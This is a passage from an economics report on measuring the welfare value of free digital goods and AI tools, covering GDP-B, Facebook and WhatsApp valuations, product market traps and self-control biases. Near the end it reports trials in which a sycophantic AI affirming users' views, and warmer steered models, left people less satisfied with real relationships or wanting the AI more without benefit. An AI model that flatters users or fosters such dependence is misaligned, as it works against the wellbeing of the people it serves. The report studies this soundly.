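| Twice the median valuation | $780 | 1.84% |
| Line without the extreme offers | $2,152 | 1.91% |
| Line with all the offers | $8,126 | 2.20% |

Facebook's estimated welfare gain is $231 billion if the two most extreme of the twelve offers are dropped and $1,013 billion if they are kept. The published headline uses the lower figure, and UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* gives both. Dropping the extremes is a reasonable precaution, but the resulting $2,152 can't be the price at which nobody would keep Facebook, because it is about $233 a month in 2017 dollars and more than a fifth of participants refused $1,000.

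The headline figure also uses only the last term of the formula, (w* − w)z. Adding the 2wz term with the same $506 would raise the 14-year addition from 1.54 points to about 2.2. If w is instead zero, as it would be for people who already use Facebook as much as they like, the addition is about 1.9 points. The headline figure is too low in both cases by the researchers' own formula, though the choice of reservation price affects the result more.

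### Messaging apps and phone cameras

Other services are harder to monitor than Facebook, so the researchers ran further experiments in a Dutch university laboratory, where they could check on participants in person. Brynjolfsson, Diewert and colleagues report in the paper's appendix that 426 participants decided whether to give up each of eight services for a month in return for sums between €1 and €500. Anyone selected to give up a service changed their password to a random code, which the researchers sealed in an envelope.

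The median valuation was €536 a month for WhatsApp, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and €7 for Instagram. Although 71% of participants used Skype, its median valuation was €0.18, probably because other services offered much the same calls. Participants said in interviews that they could not reach their friends without WhatsApp. The researchers note that the loss would be much smaller if everyone switched to another app together.

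If ten million Dutch people valued WhatsApp as these students did, it would have added 1.37 percentage points a year to growth. Official Dutch GDP grew by about 9.5% between late 2008 and late 2017, or roughly one point a year, so WhatsApp alone would have added more than all the growth in official GDP. The €536 valuation is higher than any offer the students saw, so it is extrapolated from the fitted curve. The researchers present the Dutch figures only as a rough guide to size, since students do not represent the country.

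The researchers asked 213 students to name the smallest sum they would accept to go a month without their phone camera, then drew a random price. If the price exceeded a student's figure, the student was paid that price and had the camera covered with signed tape that broke when peeled. As with the subscription bids in *PRISM-X*, students gained nothing by naming a false figure. The fitted median was €68 a month, while the whole camera cost $20 to $35 to manufacture.

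GDP measures free goods poorly. If people stop buying cameras because their phones now include one at no extra charge, GDP falls by what they used to spend on cameras, and their consumer surplus rises by the same amount. Under the total income method, phone cameras added 0.21 percentage points a year to Dutch growth.

The 2019 working paper version of *GDP-B* gave figures about three times as high as the 2023 manuscript's, at 0.63 for cameras and 4.10 for WhatsApp. The size of the revision suggests that the 2019 version compared a year's valuation with a quarter's GDP. The 2023 manuscript compares quarterly valuations with quarterly GDP, but it multiplies the monthly valuation by four instead of three. Multiplying by three would give about 0.16 for cameras and, if the WhatsApp figure contains the same error, about 1.0 for WhatsApp.

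### How AI would enter

AI tools already existed in 2025, so only the change in their surplus adds to growth from then on. The Stanford surveys put that surplus at $116 billion in July 2025, $172 billion in March 2026 and $183 billion in July 2026. US GDP was about $29.3 trillion in 2024, according to *Accounting for free goods in GDP*.

| Quantity | Amount | Share of 2024 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Level of surplus, March 2026 | $172 billion | 0.59% |
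| Change, July 2025 to March 2026 | $56 billion | 0.19% |
| Change, July 2025 to July 2026 | $67 billion | 0.23% |
| Change, July 2025 to March 2026, at median valuations | $12 billion | 0.04% |

The rise in surplus from $116 billion to $172 billion over eight months equals about 0.19% of GDP. It adds slightly less than that to growth, because surplus has to grow as fast as GDP just to keep the growth rate unchanged. If GDP in current prices rose by 5% over a year, the first $6 billion or so of the increase would add nothing. That leaves about 0.2 percentage points for the year to July 2026, around four times the total income method's estimate for Facebook.

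The comparison with Facebook is unfair, however, because the Facebook estimate multiplies users by the median valuation and the AI estimate uses the mean. At median valuations, AI added about 0.04 points over the eight months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose the median for Facebook so that extreme answers would not drive the result. The same reasoning would apply to AI, and in any case a growth series has to use the same statistic for every product.

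Estimates of changes are also more fragile than estimates of levels. If the 2025 mean counted valuations only up to $400 and the 2026 mean up to $500, as Collis's slides suggest, using the same limit for both would cut the eight-month change to less than $40 billion. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, so without new users GDP-B would have shown AI reducing growth even as the companies sold more of it.

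### Other ways to count free digital goods

Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik treat advertising-funded content as barter. The viewer supplies a service by watching advertisements and receives content in return, and the accounts record both. If a platform spends $100 of advertising money on content for a household, GDP rises by $100. The household consumes $100 of content and produces $100 of viewing, which the platform uses up as an input.

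The barter approach relies on sums that companies pay, so it fits the existing accounts and needs no survey. But advertising revenue does not track surplus, as Brynjolfsson (2025) argues in a talk also titled *GDP-B*. The approach also adds nothing for Wikipedia, which carries no advertising, or for a chatbot funded by investors.

Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura leave GDP as it is and propose a second total, expanded GDP. They argue that free information helps people get more out of what they buy. A route planner saves petrol, for example, and an AI assistant that explains how to fix a boiler saves the cost of a repair visit. They call this output-saving technical change, because people reach the same welfare with less output. GDP falls when a household skips the repair visit, but expanded GDP adds back what the advice was worth to that household.

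In practice, expanded GDP depends on much the same number as GDP-B, the money value of free information to its users, so it has the same measurement problems. Axios' *The global push to reinvent GDP* (2019) reports that Hulten, who did not work on GDP-B, called the Facebook estimate "too large to be ignored".

Another approach uses prices that people do pay. *Accounting for Innovations in Consumer Digital Services* measures how intensively households use their devices and builds a quality-adjusted price index for network access. If people get far more out of the same monthly internet bill, the price of access has in effect fallen and real output has risen. This adjustment adds 0.6 percentage points a year to US growth over the last decade of the study, which ends in 2017. The approach follows GDP's own rules more closely than GDP-B does, but it attributes the gain to access in general, so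 it can't be used to work out how much came from any one service.

### Whether surplus belongs in a growth figure

In the national accounts, total spending equals total production and total income. Adding $102 billion for Facebook breaks that equality, because nobody sold the extra services or earned income from them. *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) raises the question of who should be credited with producing them.

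Paul Schreyer, then the OECD's director of statistics, later answered that households produce it themselves, by combining the free service with their own time and devices to make leisure. That restores the match but changes the size of the estimate. A referee for the GDP-B paper calculated that 202 million Americans spending 240 hours a year on Facebook, at a wage of $20 an hour, would produce almost $970 billion, nearly ten times the WTA figure. It would also be hard to justify counting time on Facebook as production while leaving out unpaid work such as cooking.

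Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that GDP measures production, which is why a separate measure is needed. That is fair as long as GDP-B stays separate, but its total still combines two kinds of value. GDP counts bread at its price, which is what one more loaf is worth, whereas the WTA for Facebook (the amount a person would accept to give it up) covers everything the person gets from it. The researchers say the total income method does not rely on consumer surplus, but for a free service the amount they add is the consumer surplus.

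The reservation-price version is easier to defend because it treats a free good as Hicks proposed treating any new good. Statistical offices already accept part of this principle when they adjust for quality, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has done for smartphones since 2018 and the UK since 2011.

Every good produces consumer surplus, not only free ones. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* objects that adding the surplus of a few goods is selective, since the surplus of others may have fallen over the same years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the value of older activities such as cooking probably changes slowly, so leaving them out has little effect on growth. That may be true of cooking, but it is much less true of products that free services displaced. When WhatsApp replaced text messages, for example, GDP reflected the lost revenue, but nobody measured the surplus that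 texting had provided.

A fuller approach is to value all goods. In his talk, Brynjolfsson described surveys of about 33,000 Americans covering digital goods and 264 traditional items, from eggs to health insurance. In these very preliminary results, 24 categories of digital goods together gave a surplus of $900 a month, around 18% of average income.

Adding up the values of a full basket of goods can count the same value more than once. A chatbot is useless without electricity, an internet connection and a device. Someone asked to give up any one of these will include the chatbot in the price they demand, so a sum over all four goods counts the chatbot four times. Substitutes make the sum too low, because people ask little to give up one map app when they can use another. The $900 figure allows for substitutes within a category but not between categories. Overlaps between categories would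 distort a growth figure less than a total if they stayed constant, but they are changing as AI spreads into the other categories.

### Whether surveys are good enough

Survey answers are weaker evidence than the sales records and tax returns that national accountants use. Even a survey with real stakes and nearly 3,000 people produced a confidence interval of $79 billion to $132 billion for Facebook's value in 2017. That range is too wide to detect a yearly change of a few billion dollars.

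The results also vary between surveys. In Brynjolfsson's basket survey, run in December 2024 and March 2025, the median value of ChatGPT alone was $25 a month. In the same group's AI surveys, which recruited through the same website, the median value of all AI tools together was $0.52 in December 2024 and $3.39 in July 2025. People should value all AI tools at least as much as one of them. Differences in the questions or in who counted as a user may explain the gap, but it is far larger than any year's growth.

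The researchers' main defence is that GDP implicitly values free services at zero, which is certainly wrong. They also plan larger samples and regular survey waves, with language models standing in for some respondents. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo's median valuations of Facebook did not differ significantly from those of human samples between 2016 and 2024. But some of the human results had been published by 2019, so the model may have learned them in training. Even if the method works for Facebook, it may fail for new products that people have written little about.

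### Benefits without harms

In *Valuing free goods* (2025), a Marginal Revolution post on the paper, Tyler Cowen points out that the Facebook figure does not measure whether Facebook is good for people on net. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that WTA is already net of the time, data and attention that users feel they give up. This covers costs that users bear and notice. They add that a parallel line of research should study costs to everyone else.

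The theory behind GDP-B assumes that a household's welfare rises with every extra unit of every free good and depends only on what that household consumes. Under these assumptions, a free good cannot harm its user or other households. Products that people use but would prefer did not exist violate both assumptions.

In the invented town, GDP-B would add the assistant's $10,000 of surplus to the $6,000 that residents spent on call screening and application tools, for a total of $16,000, although the town gained only about $4,000. If surveyors also measured the surplus from screening, it would grow with the number of scams, because people who receive more fraudulent calls would want more money to give up the screening.

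GDP-B could in principle subtract some of this harm. Brynjolfsson's basket includes experimental items such as not suffering identity theft, chronic pain or poor air. If AI-assisted fraud made identity theft more common, GDP-B would subtract the lost value from the total. Brynjolfsson's research group has also classified the hidden costs of free digital goods by whether they fall on individuals or society and whether they are immediate or delayed. The published growth figures for Facebook and phone cameras include none of these costs.

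### What statistical agencies have done

Official statisticians have shown interest in GDP-B but have not adopted it as their headline measure. In 2019, economists at the UK's Office for National Statistics set out possible extensions to GDP, including welfare adjustments for free goods, and acknowledged that the GDP-B approach would estimate the value consumers feel they receive. Schreyer called the work "inspiring" in 2022. He recommended measuring household production and consumption regularly in satellite accounts, official tables kept beside the main accounts, so that users can compare the results with GDP. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2022) presented *GDP-B* at a joint conference of Australia's statistics bureau and central bank.

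The United Nations' 2025 rules take the satellite-account approach, with an optional extended account for free platforms. This account is closer to the barter approach than to asking people what payment they would accept to give up a service. Kevin Fox, one of the economists who developed GDP-B, told UNSW BusinessThink that statistical offices could implement it "without jettisoning standard economic statistics".

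For now the researchers produce the figures themselves. Their advisory committee includes Schreyer, Nakamura and Soloveichik, who have proposed rival treatments. The Stanford group plans to publish GDP-B annually at first and later quarterly, like GDP.

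## Products people use but wish did not exist

An experiment with American college students suggests that one person's use of a free good can make others worse off, which the theory behind GDP-B assumes can't happen. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the app for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They would also have paid an average of $24 for all the participating students at their university, themselves included, to leave together. A survey that measured only the first amount would record TikTok as a benefit of $55 per user.

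### Access value and existence value

Access value is what a product is worth to a person when everyone else goes on using it. Existence value is what it is worth to that person for the product to exist, compared with nobody having it. The surveys of AI tools and Facebook measure access value, because they ask one person to stop using the product while everyone else continues.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a paper that the *American Economic Review* published in December 2025, set out the difference formally. Let u(1, X) be a person's well-being, in dollars, when they use a product and a share X of other people use it too. Let u(0, X) be their well-being when they do without it, and p the price. The scale starts from a world where nobody has the product, so u(0, 0) is zero. For someone who uses it:

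Access value = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

Existence value = u(1, X) − p

Someone who doesn't use the product has an access value of zero and an existence value of u(0, X), the effect of other people's use on someone who stays out. For users, the two values differ by u(0, X). Most earlier research set this effect to zero, which makes the two values equal. If the effect is a $30 loss, a user's access value is $30 higher than their existence value.

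A product market trap is a market in which many people use a product they would prefer did not exist. Each of these people benefits from having the product while others use it (positive access value), but would be better off if nobody had it (negative existence value). This can happen even to someone with perfect self-control and accurate expectations.

Suppose Ana's nine friends start joining a new messaging app. For her, the time and irritation of using the app are as bad as losing $12 a month, however many friends are on it. Staying off it is as bad as losing $5 a month for each friend who has joined, because plans move to the app and she hears about them late.

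| Friends who have joined | Cost of staying off | Cost of using | Ana's choice | Access value | Existence value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $12 | stays off | $0 | −$5 |
| 2 | $10 | $12 | stays off | $0 | −$10 |
| 3 | $15 | $12 | joins | $3 | −$12 |
| 9 | $45 | $12 | uses it | $33 | −$12 |

The first friends to join probably like the app, since they chose it when staying off had little downside. Each of them makes staying off worse for the rest, until people who dislike the app join too. Ana's access value then rises from $3 to $33, though she is no better or worse off. GDP-B, which is based on willingness to accept (WTA), would count that rise as $30 a month of growth.

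A company can raise demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't have it. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of TikTok, which hides video comments from people without an account, and X, which blocks them from seeing full threads.

### Students who would pay to close TikTok

To measure both values, Bursztyn and colleagues recruited more than 1,000 students through College Pulse, a student survey company. They asked about TikTok in July 2023, and about Instagram and navigation apps (Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze, or "Maps") in August and September. Maps served as the comparison because people mostly use navigation apps on their own, and few would feel left out without one.

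Each student chose between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks for a stated sum. The researchers then raised or lowered the sum until they had narrowed the student's valuation to a $20 range. They told students that a computer would draw a payment at random, and that one student from each university would be paid that amount to deactivate if their answers showed they would accept less. As in the phone-camera experiment, the random draw removed any reason for students to overstate their valuations.

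The first valuation covered the student's own account, with everyone else staying on. For the second, students imagined that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate for money. For the third, one randomly chosen student would decide whether to close all the participants' accounts, including their own, or leave things as they were. If a student preferred closure when no money was involved, the researchers offered payments for leaving things as they were, and the payments the student turned down showed how much closure was worth to them. Students who preferred to leave things as they were got offers of payment to accept closure.

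The researchers promised to pay each of the other students exactly what they needed to accept the closure, so the student making the choice would not have to worry about harming them. If that student went back to the app early, the closure would end for everyone.

| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this student stops | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Others have offers to stop too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
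| Everyone stops (users' view) | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Everyone stops (non-users included) | −$43 | −$9 | not asked |

A negative figure is the amount people would pay to have the product closed for four weeks. Among users, 60% preferred closure for TikTok and 46% for Instagram. Non-users wanted closure more, and would have paid an average of $65 to close TikTok and $39 to close Instagram, though the Instagram average comes from only 25 people. An ordinary surplus survey leaves out non-users because they have nothing to give up. The economist Daron Acemoglu has used these results to estimate a loss in GDP terms.

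The second row shows that the apps are worth less when fewer people use them, which economists call a network effect. But about 70% of users still wanted payment to leave when others were offered payment too. An agreement among friends to quit would therefore be hard to keep, because most of them would gain by staying on alone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people may enjoy being among the few with access.

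The evidence for a trap is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. A rough calculation from the published spread of answers gives a 95% confidence interval for the value users place on the app's existence of −$34 to −$14 for TikTok and −$20 to +$7 for Instagram. The median Instagram user placed a small positive value on the app's existence.

The result for Maps raises a further doubt, because its value fell by $32 between the first question and the third even though people are unlikely to feel left out if they don't use a route planner. The researchers suggest that some students dislike large technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. If social media's value also fell by $32 for reasons unrelated to being left out, removing that fall would make both existence values positive, at about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram.

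That correction may go too far, because annoyance at other people's phone use is a real effect of a product's existence. But some of the fall looks like a reaction to the question. The published regressions imply that about 27% of Maps users chose to close it, while only 5% said they would rather live in a world without such apps. The experiment is stronger evidence that access value overstates existence value than that existence value is negative.

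When users who wished the platforms did not exist explained in their own words why they stayed, 76% of the Instagram answers and 40% of the TikTok answers mentioned fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok answers mentioned addiction. The researchers also asked the same people how they would feel if only they left. About a third were indifferent, and another 17% or 18% expected to benefit. Fear of being left out explains part of why they stay, and weak self-control probably explains some of the rest.

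### From one campus to a world without the product

The experiment sampled college students, who use social media heavily and don't represent everyone else. Women made up 72% of the active users in the sample, and only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused liked the product more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, still a large minority. The experiment has no figure for older adults, who may worry less about missing out and use the apps more for information.

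A four-week closure on one campus also differs from a world without the product. Students said that about 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow students, so the others would have kept posting. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on the harm, since students would have nothing to miss if the product disappeared completely. The closure never took place, because the researchers needed to recruit two-thirds of the students at a university and did not manage that anywhere. Participants in the second round thought it had a 45% chance of happening, and the researchers admit that the design comes close to deception.

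The campus closure would last only four weeks, after which students would get their accounts, followers and favourite videos back, so it might appeal to them as a break. Among TikTok users, 60% chose closure, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% chose closure and 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The campus figures could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a permanent disappearance would be worth.

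Other people's use can also bring benefits. Every driver who joins a ride-hailing app makes it more useful to passengers, and existence value includes that gain because it is part of u(1, X). Non-users can benefit too. If drivers with navigation apps avoid a traffic jam, drivers without the apps spend less time in it, so u(0, X) is positive and access value understates what the product is worth. Even for TikTok, about 40% of the users in the sample did not want it shut down, and Bursztyn and colleagues call shutting down the market altogether "likely undesirable". Some of these researchers founded Nomo, a company that arranges collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

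The problem may extend beyond social media. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44% of those who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Respondents had no money at stake.

### Parents who pay for AI they would ban

Schoolwork is a likely place for an AI trap because teenagers compete for grades and places. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, ran two main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. They predicted that parents would pay more for AI when other teenagers used it, and that learning about its risks would make parents favour a ban but would not reduce what they would pay.

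The researchers measured parents' willingness to pay (WTP) for a three-month premium AI subscription worth $60. Parents stated the most they would pay if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. A computer then drew a cash bonus for one in every hundred parents. Those who had stated more than the bonus paid for the subscription by giving up the bonus, and the others got the cash.

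In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in peer use. Raising peer use from 20% to 80% increased it by more than 60%, or around $11 according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), an announcement from a research cluster that includes one of the researchers.

Every parent answered all four scenarios together, which may have prompted some to raise their figure from one scenario to the next. The researchers also based the payout on the scenario closest to actual use in the parent's state. Actual use was above 70% in every place they observed except South Dakota, so the answers for 20% and 40% almost never affected the payout, though parents did not know that.

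About half of the parents also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used a chatbot without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a test taken without it. This shifted parents' beliefs about AI's effect on thinking skills by 0.43 standard deviations, from expecting a benefit on average to expecting harm. Their willingness to pay fell by only $0.36, with a confidence interval from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83. But 57% of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the parents who had read only about its benefits.

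Parents might pay more when others use AI because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues told some of a group of 674 other parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI, and told the rest that 80% did. The higher figure had no clear effect on how good parents thought the product was or on their support for a ban, so pressure to keep up is the more likely explanation.

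In the first experiment, 458 of the 993 parents preferred a ban but let their child use AI at least occasionally. The most common reason they gave was pressure to keep up, but only 20% gave it. About 13% said they allowed AI only outside schoolwork, and another 13% said they limited or supervised it. Neither group is obviously in a trap. The researchers consider 20% a lower bound because people leave things out of short written answers.

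The study measures demand for one subscription and support for a ban. It does not estimate AI's existence value, because nobody stated a sum for a world without AI and the question about a ban covered only students. Opinion polls cover the broader question but do not involve sums of money. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. Such answers probably also reflect worries about jobs or misinformation, which are part of existence value, and respondents give up nothing by answering this way.

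The Stanford estimate of $172 billion a year measures what access to AI is worth to users when other people have it too. If going without AI while others have it would leave each of the 115 million users worse off by $10 a month, about $14 billion of that total reflects the harm of being left behind, not a benefit of AI. If other people's AI use helps those who go without it, the total is too low. The estimate also leaves out any effect, good or bad, that AI has on Americans who don't use it.

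### Models in which sensible choices lower welfare

People can also harm others through shared work. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model pairs of people who produce something together, such as a report, and split its benefit equally. Each person does their half by hand, has AI do it, or does nothing.

Writing half a report by hand takes c_h in effort and produces work worth b, split equally between the two partners. Using AI takes less effort, c_a, and produces work worth b − m × (the share of people using AI). Here m measures model collapse, the loss of quality that can occur when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. People gradually copy whichever choice currently has the higher payoff.

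The researchers use the values b = 4.5, c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5 in one set of examples. Without AI, everyone works by hand, because the author's share of 2.25 is more than the effort of 2, and everyone ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Their formulas then give these results for different values of m:

| Quality lost if everyone uses AI (m) | Share using AI | Access value | Existence value |
|---|---|---|---|
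| 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | −0.25 |

The third row is a product market trap. A person who goes back to working by hand puts in 0.5 more effort and improves the report by 0.8, but half of that improvement goes to the partner. The person gains only 0.4 from 0.5 of extra effort, so nobody goes back.

In the last row, AI has become so poor that people do no better using it than working by hand. Those who still work by hand put in as much effort as before and sometimes get worse work from their partners, so they end up below 2.5, and AI users end up at the same level. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would have done a task without it and some still do it by hand. This holds however quality declines, as long as it falls as use rises.

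In the model, AI raises welfare when it does tasks that nobody would otherwise do, even if quality falls. The researchers give meeting transcripts and code documentation as examples. They expect harm in fiction, journalism and scientific research, where people already had good reasons to do the work and AI output is likely to end up in training data.

In Baumann and colleagues' model, AI lowers welfare only if model collapse occurs, and there is little sign of collapse so far. Korinek and McKelvey found that AI of a given quality kept getting much cheaper while use was growing quickly. Baumann and colleagues reply that early damage may be subtle and build up. They also assume that AI's work is never better than a person's, which is true of fewer tasks as models improve. Finally, they assume that people can't choose their partners, but an editor who can recognise careless AI work and refuse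 to pay for it puts the cost back on the person who submitted it.

However, the trap can occur without collapse. The table's third row would be the same if AI's half of a report were worth 0.8 less than a person's, no matter how many people used AI. People would still choose AI because a partner bears half the loss. The most important assumption is that people share the results of poor work and can't easily tell who was responsible.

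Other models produce the same outcome in different ways. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm automates to take sales from its rivals. When all firms do this, the gains cancel out, and firms lose sales because automation has reduced demand for one another's products; their profits fall too. Talking to one another would not solve the problem, because each firm earns more by automating whatever the others do.

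*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) describes a market in which cheaper AI content lowers prices but also clutters the market for everyone. If buyers mind the clutter enough, total welfare falls along with prices. Statisticians would record the lower prices as higher real output. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), heavy AI use spreads errors and weakens people's ability to spot them. Like the collaboration model, both models show what could happen under stated assumptions, and applying them to a particular product requires evidence that the assumptions hold.

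### Three AI tools

A translation tool is unlikely to be a trap. Someone who uses it to read a foreign letter gets the same benefit however many other people use it, so access value and existence value should be close. Existence value may even be higher, because a shopkeeper who has never opened the tool can serve a foreign customer who uses it. But the tool may also drive human translators out of business. Users who gave it up would then have no alternative, so their WTA would rise even though the tool was no better. Even in the Maps experiment, one respondent used navigation apps because "it is what everyone uses".

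A coding assistant is harder to judge. A freelance programmer who refuses one may lose clients to rivals who finish in half the time, so her access value is high. If everyone adopts the assistant, competition might halve the price of a job. Unless clients then order twice as much work, she earns less, and she and most of her colleagues may wish the assistant did not exist. In that case, an experiment like the campus one, run among programmers, would find a trap, in which most of them value their own access but would prefer that nobody had the assistant.

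But her clients now pay half as much for the same software. When a seller loses income because prices fall, which economists call a pecuniary externality, the buyers gain what the seller loses. Existence value therefore has to include everyone the product affects. For the coding assistant, the total could be positive even if the value is negative for every programmer. A student's distress at being left out of TikTok does not lower anyone's bills, so no such gain offsets it.

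The closest case to the parents' dilemma is an AI essay writer in a class where the teacher gives an A to the best ten of thirty students. Suppose the tool saves each student time worth $60 but reduces her learning, a loss worth $80. A student who goes without it while others use it falls in the ranking, which costs her $100. Her access value is $60 − $80 + $100 = $80. If everyone uses the tool equally well, the ranking doesn't change, so her existence value is $60 − $80 = −$20.

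If the loss of learning were worth only $40, her existence value would be +$20 and there would be no trap, although the students would be competing just as hard. If the teacher marked against a fixed standard, the $100 would disappear, and a student who lost $20 by using the tool would stop using it. She keeps using a tool that harms her learning because of the ranking. This assumes she knows what writing the essay would have taught her.

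## When users misjudge what helps them

The student with the essay writer knew she was learning less because of the tool. If she had believed it was teaching her to write, she would have wanted more money to give it up, and a survey would have counted her mistake as a benefit. Willingness to accept (WTA) measures welfare only if people know what is good for them and choose accordingly. Economists make the same assumption when they infer from a purchase that the buyer is better off, an inference they call revealed preference. The assumption can fail even for a product that nobody else uses.

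### How a valuation goes wrong

Suppose a woman watches a video feed for 100 minutes a day but would, on reflection, rather stop after 69. The value of each extra minute falls at a steady rate and reaches zero at the 69th. The later minutes leave her worse off because she loses sleep, and together they undo about a fifth of the good that the first 69 did. Suppose the remaining benefit is worth $19 a month to her.

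If she foresees that she will go on watching for 100 minutes, she asks for $19 in the survey, which is the correct value. If she expects to stop at 69 minutes from now on, she asks for about $24. If she includes the craving she feels while watching, which lasts until the 100th minute, she asks for $50. Poor self-control therefore inflates a valuation when people overlook it or include the craving in their price, but otherwise doesn't distort the measure.

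People's experience with a product can bias their answers in either direction. Someone used to one may judge a month without it by the first few days, which are the worst, and ask for too much money to give it up. Someone who has barely tried an AI assistant doesn't know what it can do and may accept too little. Inexperience may partly explain why the December 2024 median was as low as $0.52.

People also misjudge what a product does. A patient overvalues a chatbot by believing its wrong diagnosis, or undervalues it by dismissing a correct one. The error in valuation equals the gap between the believed and actual effects, multiplied by what each unit of the effect is worth to the person.

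The hardest case is a product that changes what people want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Someone who has talked to a companion app every night for a year may truthfully say they would need $300 to give it up for a month, even though a year ago they would have paid to avoid becoming so attached. The $300 is accurate by their current preferences but too high by their earlier ones. A music appreciation course also changes people's tastes, but few would discount its value for that reason.

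### A month without Facebook

The best measurements of these errors come from studies of social media that predate today's chatbots. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They gained about an hour a day, and spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement.

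People demanded payment to give up Facebook for a month, though doing so made them, on average, slightly happier. After the month ended, they used Facebook about 23% less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics may overstate consumer surplus.

Valuations may have fallen because people discovered that they had overrated Facebook, in which case their first valuation was a mistake. Or people may have lost the habit and fallen out of touch with what their friends were posting, so that Facebook really was worth less to them than before. The experiment included only people who would accept $102 or less to stop using Facebook, so it provides little evidence about the users who valued it most.

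A later experiment, reported in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021), separated habit from self-control. It involved roughly 2,000 American adults in 2020, according to Brookings' *Digital addiction*. The researchers paid some of them to use social media less for three weeks, and their use fell by about 39%. These people still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The researchers also gave some participants an optional tool for limiting their own future screen time. The tool cut use by about 16%, and people with no self-control problem would have had little reason to use it.

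Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, the same proportion as in the video feed example. The estimate depends on their economic model. Because it is a share of minutes, it doesn't mean that 31% of the surplus is false, and in the example that much overuse destroys a fifth of the benefit. They also find that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and largely ignore habit, which is when valuations come out too high.

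It is unclear how far this carries over to AI. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet stops when the spreadsheet works, whereas a feed has no natural end. Companion chatbots are much closer to the feed.

### Wanting a chatbot and benefiting from it

The nearest AI counterpart to the Facebook study is the 2026 experiment, described earlier, that paid heavy ChatGPT users $40 a week to stop using AI assistants. They became less lonely and spent more time with other people. They may not have considered these benefits when they accepted the payment. The assistants could still be valuable to them, since a person can be less lonely and also get less done.

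Surveys of companion users suggest the same thing but are weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for companionship predicts lower well-being, and that reduced human contact links the two. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship, but higher well-being among heavier users overall. Neither study assigned anyone to use a companion, and unhappy people may simply be more likely to look for one.

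Randomised trials avoid that problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,364 Americans discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one or a challenging one, or with no AI. People with the affirming AI felt better after each conversation than people with the neutral one. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others as before. The difference is small, but a user would have trouble noticing its cause, because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did, and their friends seemed worse by comparison.

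Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether wanting and liking can diverge. They adjusted the internal workings of one AI model to make it warmer or colder, then had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

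People who had the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points. Their emotional and social health was no different. About 23% of all participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. A survey after the month might well have found that people valued the warm chatbot more, even though their health was no better.

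The cold versions had the opposite problem. People liked them more with each session, so a valuation in the first week would have been too low. However, nobody in this trial put a monetary value on the AI, and the randomised comparison is between warm and cold AI, so it can't show what either is worth compared with no AI.

Other results are less worrying. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks while a comparison group played word games. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported more desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which contradicts a simple story in which the chatbot replaces people.

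### Answers that agree too much

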